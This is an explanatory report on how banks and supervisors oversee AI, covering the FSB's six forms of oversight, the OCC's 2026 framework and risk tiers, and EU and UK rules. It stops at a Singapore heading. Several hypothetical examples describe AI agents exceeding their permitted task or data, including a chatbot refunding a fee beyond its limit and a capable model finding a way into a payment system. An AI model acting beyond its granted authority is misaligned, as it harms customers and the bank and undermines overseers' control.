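# Human oversight of AI in financial supervision and its limits

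## What is financial supervision, and what does human oversight of AI mean in it?

Financial supervision is the continuing examination of banks and other financial firms by public authorities. They aim to find weaknesses while a firm can still fix them, before depositors lose money or the trouble spreads. Banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score borrowers, catch fraud and answer customers, and supervisors expect people inside the bank to keep control of those systems. Supervisors increasingly use AI tools too, although people do most of the supervising. Human oversight of AI in finance therefore involves several jobs, done by people with different powers and access to different information.

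### What a bank supervisor does

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for example, supervises national banks in the United States. Under its *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the central handbook for OCC examiners, the agency has to see that banks operate safely and soundly, give fair access to financial services, treat customers fairly and obey the law. To do this, examiners inspect each bank and judge its risks and whether it has the policies, processes, staff and controls to manage them. They spend most of their effort where the risk is highest. They do not run the bank or approve its daily decisions.

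An examination starts with planning and a request for information. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, a booklet on smaller banks, includes a standard request letter. Examiners then read files, question staff and test controls, at least partly on the bank's premises. A full-scope examination must be thorough enough to support a rating of the whole bank. The current US rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The examination generally ends in a written report. An earlier edition of the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* calls for a full-scope examination every 12 or 18 months. Between full-scope examinations, examiners monitor the bank and may examine a single subject.

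If examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written concern addressed to the bank's board and management. As FindKnowDo's *OCC Revises Policy and Procedures for Handling "Matters Requiring Attention"* explains, management must correct the problem in good time and examiners must follow it up. Formal enforcement actions, including fines, are more severe.

Supervision applies judgement to one firm at a time, whereas an agency that makes a rule publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a text that binds every firm within its scope. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a US rule about supervision, went through this process. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed it in October 2025, received about 36 comments according to Banking Dive, and finalised it in August 2026.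 The rule took effect on 2 November and defines the "unsafe or unsound practice" that can justify enforcement. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarises this as a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if it continued, would be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

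The boundary between the two activities is less clear in practice. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that examiners' findings often work as mandates although they are formally non-binding, and sees the rule as a check on examiners' discretion. The rule also prioritizes material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). Human oversight of AI consists largely of these three things, so an examiner who thinks a bank's human review is weak may now have to explain what financial harm could result, at least at the OCC and FDIC. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

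### What banks use AI for

Banks use three broad kinds of AI, and each gives the person checking it a different task. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives examples of all three. It comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them.

Predictive models are the oldest kind. They learn from past data to estimate something specific, such as the chance that a borrower will default. One large regional bank uses such a model on its loans to small and medium-sized businesses. In 2022 the model flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The FSB doesn't say how many sound businesses the model also flagged. The bank also reports that over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default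 after the bank contacted them early, but some might have recovered without that contact.

Generative AI produces new text, images or code. A medium-sized commercial bank uses it to extract figures from loan applicants' financial documents and to draft the written case for the credit approver. Preparing a preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. The tool's data extraction is "over 80%" accurate, which could leave almost a fifth of the data wrong, so the approver's review is needed to catch errors.

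AI agents go further, planning and carrying out multi-step tasks and using other software to do so. A large international bank has an agent that looks for new scam patterns around the clock and writes detection rules to stop them. It has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, 29% in pilots and 23% more widely.

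A bank can compare a prediction with what later happened. Generated text often has no single right version to compare it with, and a small change in the instructions can change the text a lot. An agent may also have acted before anyone reads its output.

### Three places where a person may check a machine

Bank staff check the bank's AI, and examiners check the bank, including how well its staff do that checking. Supervisory staff also check the AI tools they use in their own work, known as suptech. This last kind of checking gets less attention, but financial authorities were already using AI to supervise more efficiently in 2024, according to an FSB release carried in Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority now wants to become an "agentic regulator", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's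 *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

A bank checks its AI systems at two levels. In output review, a person looks at what the system produced in a particular case. In model risk management, the bank validates, monitors and documents the quantitative models it relies on. Before a model goes into use, staff test it on data it did not learn from, because a model can fit its training data closely and still fail on new cases. Once it is in use, they watch for drift, which occurs when the data or the model's behaviour moves away from what they tested, and compare its results with real outcomes or with another model's. The FSB wants people who did not build the system to do this later monitoring. If the results are poor, the bank may adjust the model's outputs, confine it to less risky uses, rebuild it or retire it. A bank may also decide not to deploy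 a model at all. One large bank in the FSB's case studies developed a machine-learning model for its trading business but kept the simpler model already in use, because the new one did not consistently beat it and its training data did not represent the data it would meet.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers along similar lines. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight retrains or redesigns the system using evidence from many cases, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A bank could staff every layer itself and still need an outside examiner, because the examiner has no stake in what the bank concludes.

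Suppose a bakery applies to its bank for a $150,000 loan. A generative tool drafts a summary of the bakery's accounts but misreads annual revenue of $1.02 million as $1.2 million. A predictive model then uses the wrong figure and estimates a low risk of default. The credit officer who reviews the application will probably see the mistake if she opens the accounts, but the summary is internally consistent, so she will approve the loan if she reads only that.

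Some months later, examiners review the bank's small-business lending. They ask for a list of the models in use, the test results, the record of cases in which officers overruled the system, and a sample of loan files, which may include the bakery's. Their main task is to check whether officers generally have the accounts in front of them, time to read them and permission to refuse, rather than to decide the bakery's loan again. If officers across the sample approved loans on the summary alone, the finding concerns the bank's control, and the remedy will affect every later applicant.

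Now suppose the authority has its own AI tool, which reads all the bank's loan files and flags suspicious ones for examiners. The bakery's file looks consistent, so the tool does not flag it. Supervisory staff can discover the mistake only if someone also compares unflagged files with the original accounts. The credit officer's mistake affects one loan, and a weakness that examiners overlook affects one bank's lending, but the authority's tool can miss the same kind of problem at every bank where examiners use it.

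### Six forms of human oversight

Under the tenth of the FSB's twelve sound practices, human oversight should suit the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The June 2026 draft lists six common forms of oversight. The final version, published in October, keeps the practice and adds material on agents, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

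| Form | What people do | Example in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each AI decision before it takes effect. | A credit officer signs off every business loan that the system recommends. |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI systems monitor performance and alert people, who stay in control. | Software tracks the lending model's error rate and warns staff when it rises. |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person watches the system and steps in periodically or when needed. | A chatbot handles routine questions, and an employee takes over when a customer becomes frustrated. |
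| Human-in-command | People set how much autonomy the system has and within what limits, without approving single decisions. | Managers let an agent make the bank's own small payments up to a fixed sum and bar it from customers' money. |
| Kill switch | People halt the system or cut back what it can do. | A trading desk shuts off a faulty trading algorithm. |
| Contestability | People affected by an output can appeal and obtain redress. | A customer challenges a loan refusal that she suspects of bias. |

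A bank will usually want several of these six forms of oversight at once, as they are not successive levels. A kill switch is of little use unless a person or monitoring software notices when it is needed. An appeal comes after the decision and depends on the customer suspecting an error; the bakery would have no reason to complain, because it got its loan. The FSB considers human-in-the-loop suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and expects banks to need AI-in-the-loop as they put AI to more uses. Human-in-command is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

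The form of oversight can also depend on what counts as a decision. In the fraud case above, analysts approve every detection rule the agent proposes, so the FSB treats it as human-in-the-loop. But the bank processes millions of payments a day and sends customers thousands of fraud warnings, too many for analysts to approve each one. If each payment counts as a decision, the oversight is at most human-on-the-loop.

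Sources also use the labels differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human-in-command as ultimate human authority over the system, but illustrates it with a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. By the FSB's definitions, that looks more like human-in-the-loop. If a bank tells its examiners that it keeps "humans in command", they would therefore still have to ask what the person does and when.

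### When oversight is meaningful

A bank can adopt any of these forms and still have oversight in name only. The FSB's test is whether people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The credit officer handling the bakery's loan has the ability if she can read accounts, has the bakery's accounts to hand and knows what kinds of mistake the tool makes. She has the authority if she can refuse the loan without first persuading three other people. Incentive is the easiest condition for banks to overlook. If the bank pays her by the number of applications she clears, she earns less when she takes the time to read them carefully.

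Sources outside finance set out much the same conditions. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that having a human in the loop is not enough alone, and that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. Neither the committee nor *Human rights in the loop* appears to treat incentive as a separate condition, as the FSB's test does. The FSB's approach seems an improvement in a business that rewards volume.

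The FSB suggests supporting the test by rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews, which should also counter automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), and by recording when they overrule the system. Banks should investigate when reviewers always agree with an agent, and when they overrule it so often that something must be wrong with it. These records are useful to an examiner but hard to interpret on their own. A credit officer may overrule the system in only one case out of a thousand because the system is excellent or because she has stopped reading the cases. To find out which, somebody has to check a sample of the loans she approved against the accounts.

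## How do US bank examiners assess a bank's use of AI?

US examiners assess a bank's use of AI during their reviews of its lending, payments, compliance and technology, as part of the risks they already examine in those areas. They have no separate examination for AI. Until November 2026 they relied mostly on general guidance about models, suppliers and cybersecurity. The OCC then became the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

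### The April 2026 guidance on models

The OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote their main guidance on model risk management in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew a handbook booklet on the subject, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

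The new guidance covers how a bank develops, validates and monitors its models, who is responsible for them, and how it checks models it buys from others. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they rely heavily on complex models or do unusual kinds of business. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. An examiner who finds an untested lending model therefore has to object to the risk the model creates rather than to the departure from guidance.

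A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Spreadsheet arithmetic and software that simply follows fixed rules do not count. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC has since given examiners a more technical reason to treat such systems differently. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the agency recognises ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that changes often, gives varying answers or runs on another company's model.

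In the bakery's case, the April guidance would apply to the model that estimated the risk of default but not to the tool that misread the revenue, where the error began. The bank would still have to manage that tool. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the agencies recognised that a bank's existing governance should inform its controls over generative AI and agents.

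In the same bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". Such a request imposes no requirements and gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act. In June, Reuters still described it as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### What examiners asked banks in 2026

By June, without waiting for new guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. One of Reuters' three sources said that AI now came up in every bank examination. A map is a sensible place to start because examiners cannot assess the oversight of a system that the bank has lost track of.

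In the June questions, examiners also asked whether a bank could shut a system down and who had the authority to do it. They asked how suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards, and whether the bank could leave a supplier after a security failure. Their central concern was that a system might go beyond its intended task or data, which can happen without a break-in. For example, a tool allowed to read a customer's card payments but not her medical details could infer an illness from her pharmacy spending.

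By October the FDIC was also questioning banks, and the questions had shifted towards AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, describes written and verbal inquiries to large, mid-size and smaller banks. Examiners asked what limits a bank sets on its agents, how it monitors and approves their actions, and whether it can trace their decisions afterwards. They also asked whether people remain involved in key decisions, whether the bank uses agents in cyber defence and whether it uses Chinese-developed models.

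Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and none of the agencies confirmed them. They are still credible because the OCC's November framework covers many of the same subjects. According to both reports, the agencies are gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC issued a framework with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) to help examiners evaluate AI in a bank's ordinary business. The term "super intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The executive branch now uses it in place of "artificial intelligence". The OCC defines it as the technologies that US law already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore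 covers even a limited customer-service chatbot at a bank.

The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, so it fills much of the gap the agencies left in April. It is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Their umbrella group had published its own examination questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

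The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. The agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, for example, the examiner should treat this as credit risk. Banks also do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, meaning the amount the board is willing to accept. Mayer Brown points out that the wording is mostly permissive, in that a bank "may" document something or "could" consider it. The OCC intends to update the text regularly as the technology and the agency's understanding of it change.

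The OCC drafted the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the content. The OCC discloses this in a footnote but doesn't say who reviewed the draft or how. An examiner would probably ask a bank for both details if the bank had produced an important document the same way.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
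|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
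| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries.

Examiners start with a system's purpose because they cannot tell whether an agent has overstepped without knowing what the bank allowed it to do. The OCC suggests that a bank write this down before it deploys a system and again after any material change. The record may state who can use the system, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The limits should be specific enough to test. Staff can easily check whether a chatbot follows a rule that it may quote a balance but never waive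 a fee, whereas "assists customers" is too vague to test.

If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the action looks reasonable. For example, a chatbot might exceed its limit by refunding a fee that the bank owed the customer. The refund is correct, but the bank now knows that the limit does not hold, and the next refund may be wrong.

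Several other components adapt familiar checks to systems that behave less predictably than older models. Validation before launch reveals less about a system whose supplier may update it a month later, so the OCC wants examiners to consider testing over the system's whole life. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), possible methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, and using one language model to grade another's output. Performance monitoring also has to cover more than whether the software is running. An agent can run without technical faults and still send money to the wrong people, so the OCC also points examiners to transaction limits and shutdown controls.

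The bank remains accountable for systems it buys. A supplier may add AI to a product the bank has used for years, or build that product on the model of a third company with which the bank has no contract. Examiners may therefore look at whether the supplier must give notice of material changes, and whether the bank can see what the supplier's agents do inside its systems. Using AI also doesn't change the bank's legal duties. If a chatbot misstates an interest rate, the bank may have broken consumer law, just as if an employee had made the mistake.

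Customers' AI agents are harder to deal with because the bank neither built nor bought them. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks to plan how to identify these agents, limit their transactions and cut off their access. The law firm also raises an unsettled question about consumer payments. If a customer gives an agent access to her account and then disputes a transfer it made, the access alone does not determine whether she authorised the transfer or who bears the loss, and the bank's reviewers cannot determine either by checking the bank's own AI.

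### What counts as human review

The OCC uses two of the six forms of oversight that the FSB lists. It defines human-in-the-loop control essentially as the FSB does, but its definition of human-on-the-loop control is stricter. The FSB allows a person to step in periodically, whereas the OCC expects active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who reads an agent's log once a week might satisfy the FSB's definition but would hardly satisfy the OCC's if the agent moves money days before each review.

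Examiners should expect more human involvement where an action has serious consequences, where the system has more autonomy and where the bank cannot easily undo the result. They should also check that the oversight works in practice. The OCC says the reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and the capacity to reject, change or stop what the system is doing, and it warns against reducing the role to "a nominal click". These requirements largely match two of the FSB's conditions, ability and authority. Greenberg Traurig and the National Law Review do not mention the third, incentive, in their accounts of this component, so examiners may have to raise the reviewer's pay themselves.

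Greenberg Traurig adds that oversight can be weakened by a high volume of approvals or by monitoring that leaves too little time to act. For example, if an agent proposes 600 supplier payments a day and one employee approves them all, the bank will have a record of human approval for every payment, but she will have only 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. That may be enough time to compare an amount with an invoice, but not to call a supplier whose bank details have just changed.

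Examiners therefore need evidence of what reviewers do, and Crowell & Moring expects that banks will have to supply it. Records of approvals and interventions can help show whether the oversight worked. System logs can show whether an agent stayed within its authority, if the bank can compare them with a written statement of that authority.

### Consequences, autonomy and the four tiers

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. The classification does not depend on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal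 drafting.

Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may consider when they apply the principle: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and its provenance, including whether the bank built the system itself or depends on another company's model. The framework also describes four tiers of risk, which the OCC offers as illustrations and Crowell & Moring reproduce.

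| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with partial or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly while a person monitors, or carries great weight in a decision; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or data access |
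| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; people fully in control | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; answers to employees' questions |

Suppose a bank runs a payment agent with one fixed rule, which is to pay any supplier invoice that matches a purchase order and is under $10,000. The bank also gives its staff a drafting assistant built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Staff use the assistant to write training notes, and it has no access to customer data.

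The payment agent belongs in Tier 1 because it makes payments without anyone approving them individually, and the bank may struggle to recover the money. If a software fault makes the agent read each invoice twice, it could pay hundreds of suppliers double before anyone looks at the accounts. The drafting assistant belongs in Tier 4. It may invent a legal requirement, but an employee can delete the sentence, and no money moves in the meantime.

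The payment agent would not count as a model under the April guidance because it only follows a fixed rule. A bank that looked for AI risk only in its model inventory could therefore miss the most dangerous system in this example, which seems a strong argument for the OCC's principle.

The drafting assistant would move up the tiers if the bank gave it more to do. It would be in Tier 3 if it summarised documents for credit memos, as the tool in the bakery's case did, and in Tier 2 if it also wrote to customers without prior approval. The underlying model stays the same, so a bank that reassesses a system only when its supplier releases a new version will miss these changes. Coding assistants are likewise in Tier 4 for general help and in Tier 2 when they alter internal code or access to data.

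However, the tiers have a weakness because human review is both a control and a factor in setting the tier. The bakery's tool belongs in Tier 3 only if a credit officer actually checks its summaries. If she approves loans based on the summary alone, the tool heavily influences the lending decision and is more like the AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. A bank that overstates its human review could therefore place a system in too low a tier and apply weaker controls to it. Examiners can correct this only by testing the review before they accept the tier.

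Technical sophistication also matters, because a more complex system may be harder to explain, and explainability is one of the seven factors. The drafting assistant's low tier also depends on it being unable to bypass its permissions. If a capable model could find a way to reach the payment system, its assigned task would be a poor guide to the harm it might do. Examiners' October questions about safeguards against agents exceeding their authority address the same problem.

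The OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about the same borderline system. Examiners should also adjust their work to a community bank's size, complexity and risk profile, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

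### What an examiner can do about a weakness

The OCC and FDIC's new standard for matters requiring attention took effect two days before the framework appeared, and it limits how examiners can use the framework. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners cannot issue a formal finding solely because a bank departs from the framework. They must identify an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, not just a possible future one, or an imprudent practice that meets the standard's test of material financial risk.

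The same lapse in human review can therefore lead to different outcomes. If nobody can stop the payment agent in time, the potential losses might justify a finding before any money is lost. If staff approve the drafting assistant's training notes without reading them, an examiner can raise the matter but would struggle to show material harm. If a chatbot has already given customers false information about fees, the bank may have violated the law even if the sums are small.

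In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on federal regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. Her concern has some force for human review in particular, because a weak reviewer may cause no visible loss for years. By the time an examiner can point to the damage, the bank may have given an AI agent much more to do.

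### Flexible guidance and its critics

In a speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that AI is changing so fast that regulators need adaptable guidance, which they should review regularly with the industry's help (ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman*, 2026). She cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which can detect previously unnoticed security flaws, as an example of this speed. She said that banks were relying on their established risk-management frameworks and that regulators should assess whether supervisory guidance was "fit for the future".

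Reuters' sources gave a similar reason in June, saying that AI was advancing much faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. The April guidance gives some support to this view. A detailed standard for generative AI, written when banks used it mostly to draft text, would have been little help to an examiner assessing an AI agent that makes payments.

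American Banker's article on the April guidance argues that its flexibility leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. It cites a Gallagher Re and MIT report that found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The growth rate is less alarming given how few people used generative AI in 2021, but the gaps in cover matter to a bank that has to judge its own exposure. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators find definitive guidance impractical while AI is changing so quickly, but insists that banks must face the risks anyway.

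The OCC's framework addresses part of this complaint. A national bank can now see which uses worry its supervisor most and what an examiner may ask about them. But the framework sets no standard, so a bank cannot show that it has complied or be sure that an examiner will be satisfied. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have issued no equivalent for the banks they supervise.

Many banks will probably treat the framework as more than a resource for examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, and Greenberg Traurig recommends that banks consider whether their existing controls address its themes. If banks do treat it this way, the American Action Forum's complaint about examiners' findings would apply to the framework too, and banks would bear some of the cost of a rule without the public comment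 that normally precedes one.

In late November, the FDIC issued a request for information on its examinations of banks' technology, citing agentic AI and frontier models among the reasons. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency does not want to deter banks from trying new tools, and it asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experimentation. Banks and others have 45 days from the request's official publication to reply.

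## How do authorities outside the United States supervise banks' use of AI?

US examiners have a framework to guide their questions about a bank's AI but no AI rule to enforce. A European Union (EU) law will require human oversight of some AI systems, including those that score individual borrowers, from December 2027. The United Kingdom relies on rules not written specifically for AI, and Singapore has proposed guidelines on AI risk for its whole financial sector. A bank that runs the same lending system in all three places may therefore have to show different things to different authorities.

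### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, many of which appear in an annex. One entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies, or set their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble, a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a telephone contract, and a scoring system may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

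Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

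None of this means a bank must have a person approve every loan. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. For other high-risk systems, the oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A lender could therefore use human-on-the-loop oversight, provided the person monitoring the system can intervene in practice.

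Under Article 26, the deployer (here the bank) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike the FSB's test, these conditions do not cover incentives, so a bank could meet them and still pay credit officers by the number of applications they clear.

Before a credit-scoring system goes into use, its provider assesses whether it complies with the Act, without an outside inspector. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so it carries out this assessment too. The bank must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, describe how humans will oversee it, and notify the authority that enforces the Act of the results. By default, that authority is the bank's national financial supervisor. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

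These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that providers would use to comply were late. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally exempt systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside Article 14 for years by avoiding significant design changes, which could discourage it from making needed improvements.

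The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives borrowers some protection. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where a lender is allowed to make such decisions, for example because a contract requires them, the applicant can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan refusal that the score in effect determined therefore still falls under the restriction, even if a credit officer signs it.

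### What the European Central Bank asks meanwhile

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks for safety and soundness. It does not enforce the AI Act, so the postponement leaves the ECB's own expectations in place. National authorities that enforce the Act should pass on anything relevant to the ECB's work.

The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Guide to internal models*, revised in July 2025, covers machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. A bank must be able to explain such a model and show that its performance justifies its complexity. A human reviewer has little basis for overruling a model that nobody at the bank can explain. The ECB also made banks' strategies, governance and risk management for AI part of its supervisory priorities for 2026–28. In 2025 its supervisors held workshops with 13 banks on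 their use of AI in credit scoring and fraud detection.

For lending, banks already follow guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors. Under its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), a bank that uses automated credit models should understand their limits, guard against bias and have procedures for overriding them. The guidelines cover loans to companies as well as individuals, so in this respect they are broader than the AI Act. In November 2025 the EBA compared the Act with EU banking law and found no significant contradictions. A bank that has followed the guidelines carefully should already have done part of the work needed to comply with the Act in 2027.

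### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing rules

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises large banks' safety and soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees their treatment of customers and market conduct. Both apply their existing rules to AI, and the FCA has said it does not plan to write new ones for it.

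The PRA's main text is *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of models, validate them independently and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. It also expected them to assess themselves against the principles and plan how to fix any gaps. The OCC has said it does not expect US banks to do this under its AI framework.

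The PRA's definition of a model is also broader than the one US agencies adopted in April 2026, because it allows a model's inputs and outputs to be qualitative. The generative tool that misread the bakery's revenue falls outside the US guidance, but a British examiner could reasonably treat it as a model. The examiner could then ask who validated it and how often it gets a figure wrong.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies heavily on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty does not prescribe a form of human review. If a lending system refuses creditworthy people, the bank may be in breach even if an employee approved every refusal. The duty therefore makes it harder for a bank to use a nominal reviewer as a defence, but the FCA needs evidence about outcomes, which may take months to accumulate.

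In the Bank of England and the FCA's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The survey predates the spread of AI agents, so the share of autonomous uses has probably grown.

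In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait-and-see" and said it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for. The FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The examples can help banks understand what the FCA thinks of particular controls, but they don't change the underlying rules. The FCA also commissioned the Mills Review to examine how AI could change retail finance in the longer term.

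Like the EU, the UK gives individuals separate rights under data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". It allows such decisions more freely than EU law does, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. A lender must tell an applicant about an automated decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. UK law therefore puts more weight than EU law on review after a complaint, and less on limiting when decisions may be automated.

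### Singapore's proposed guidelines

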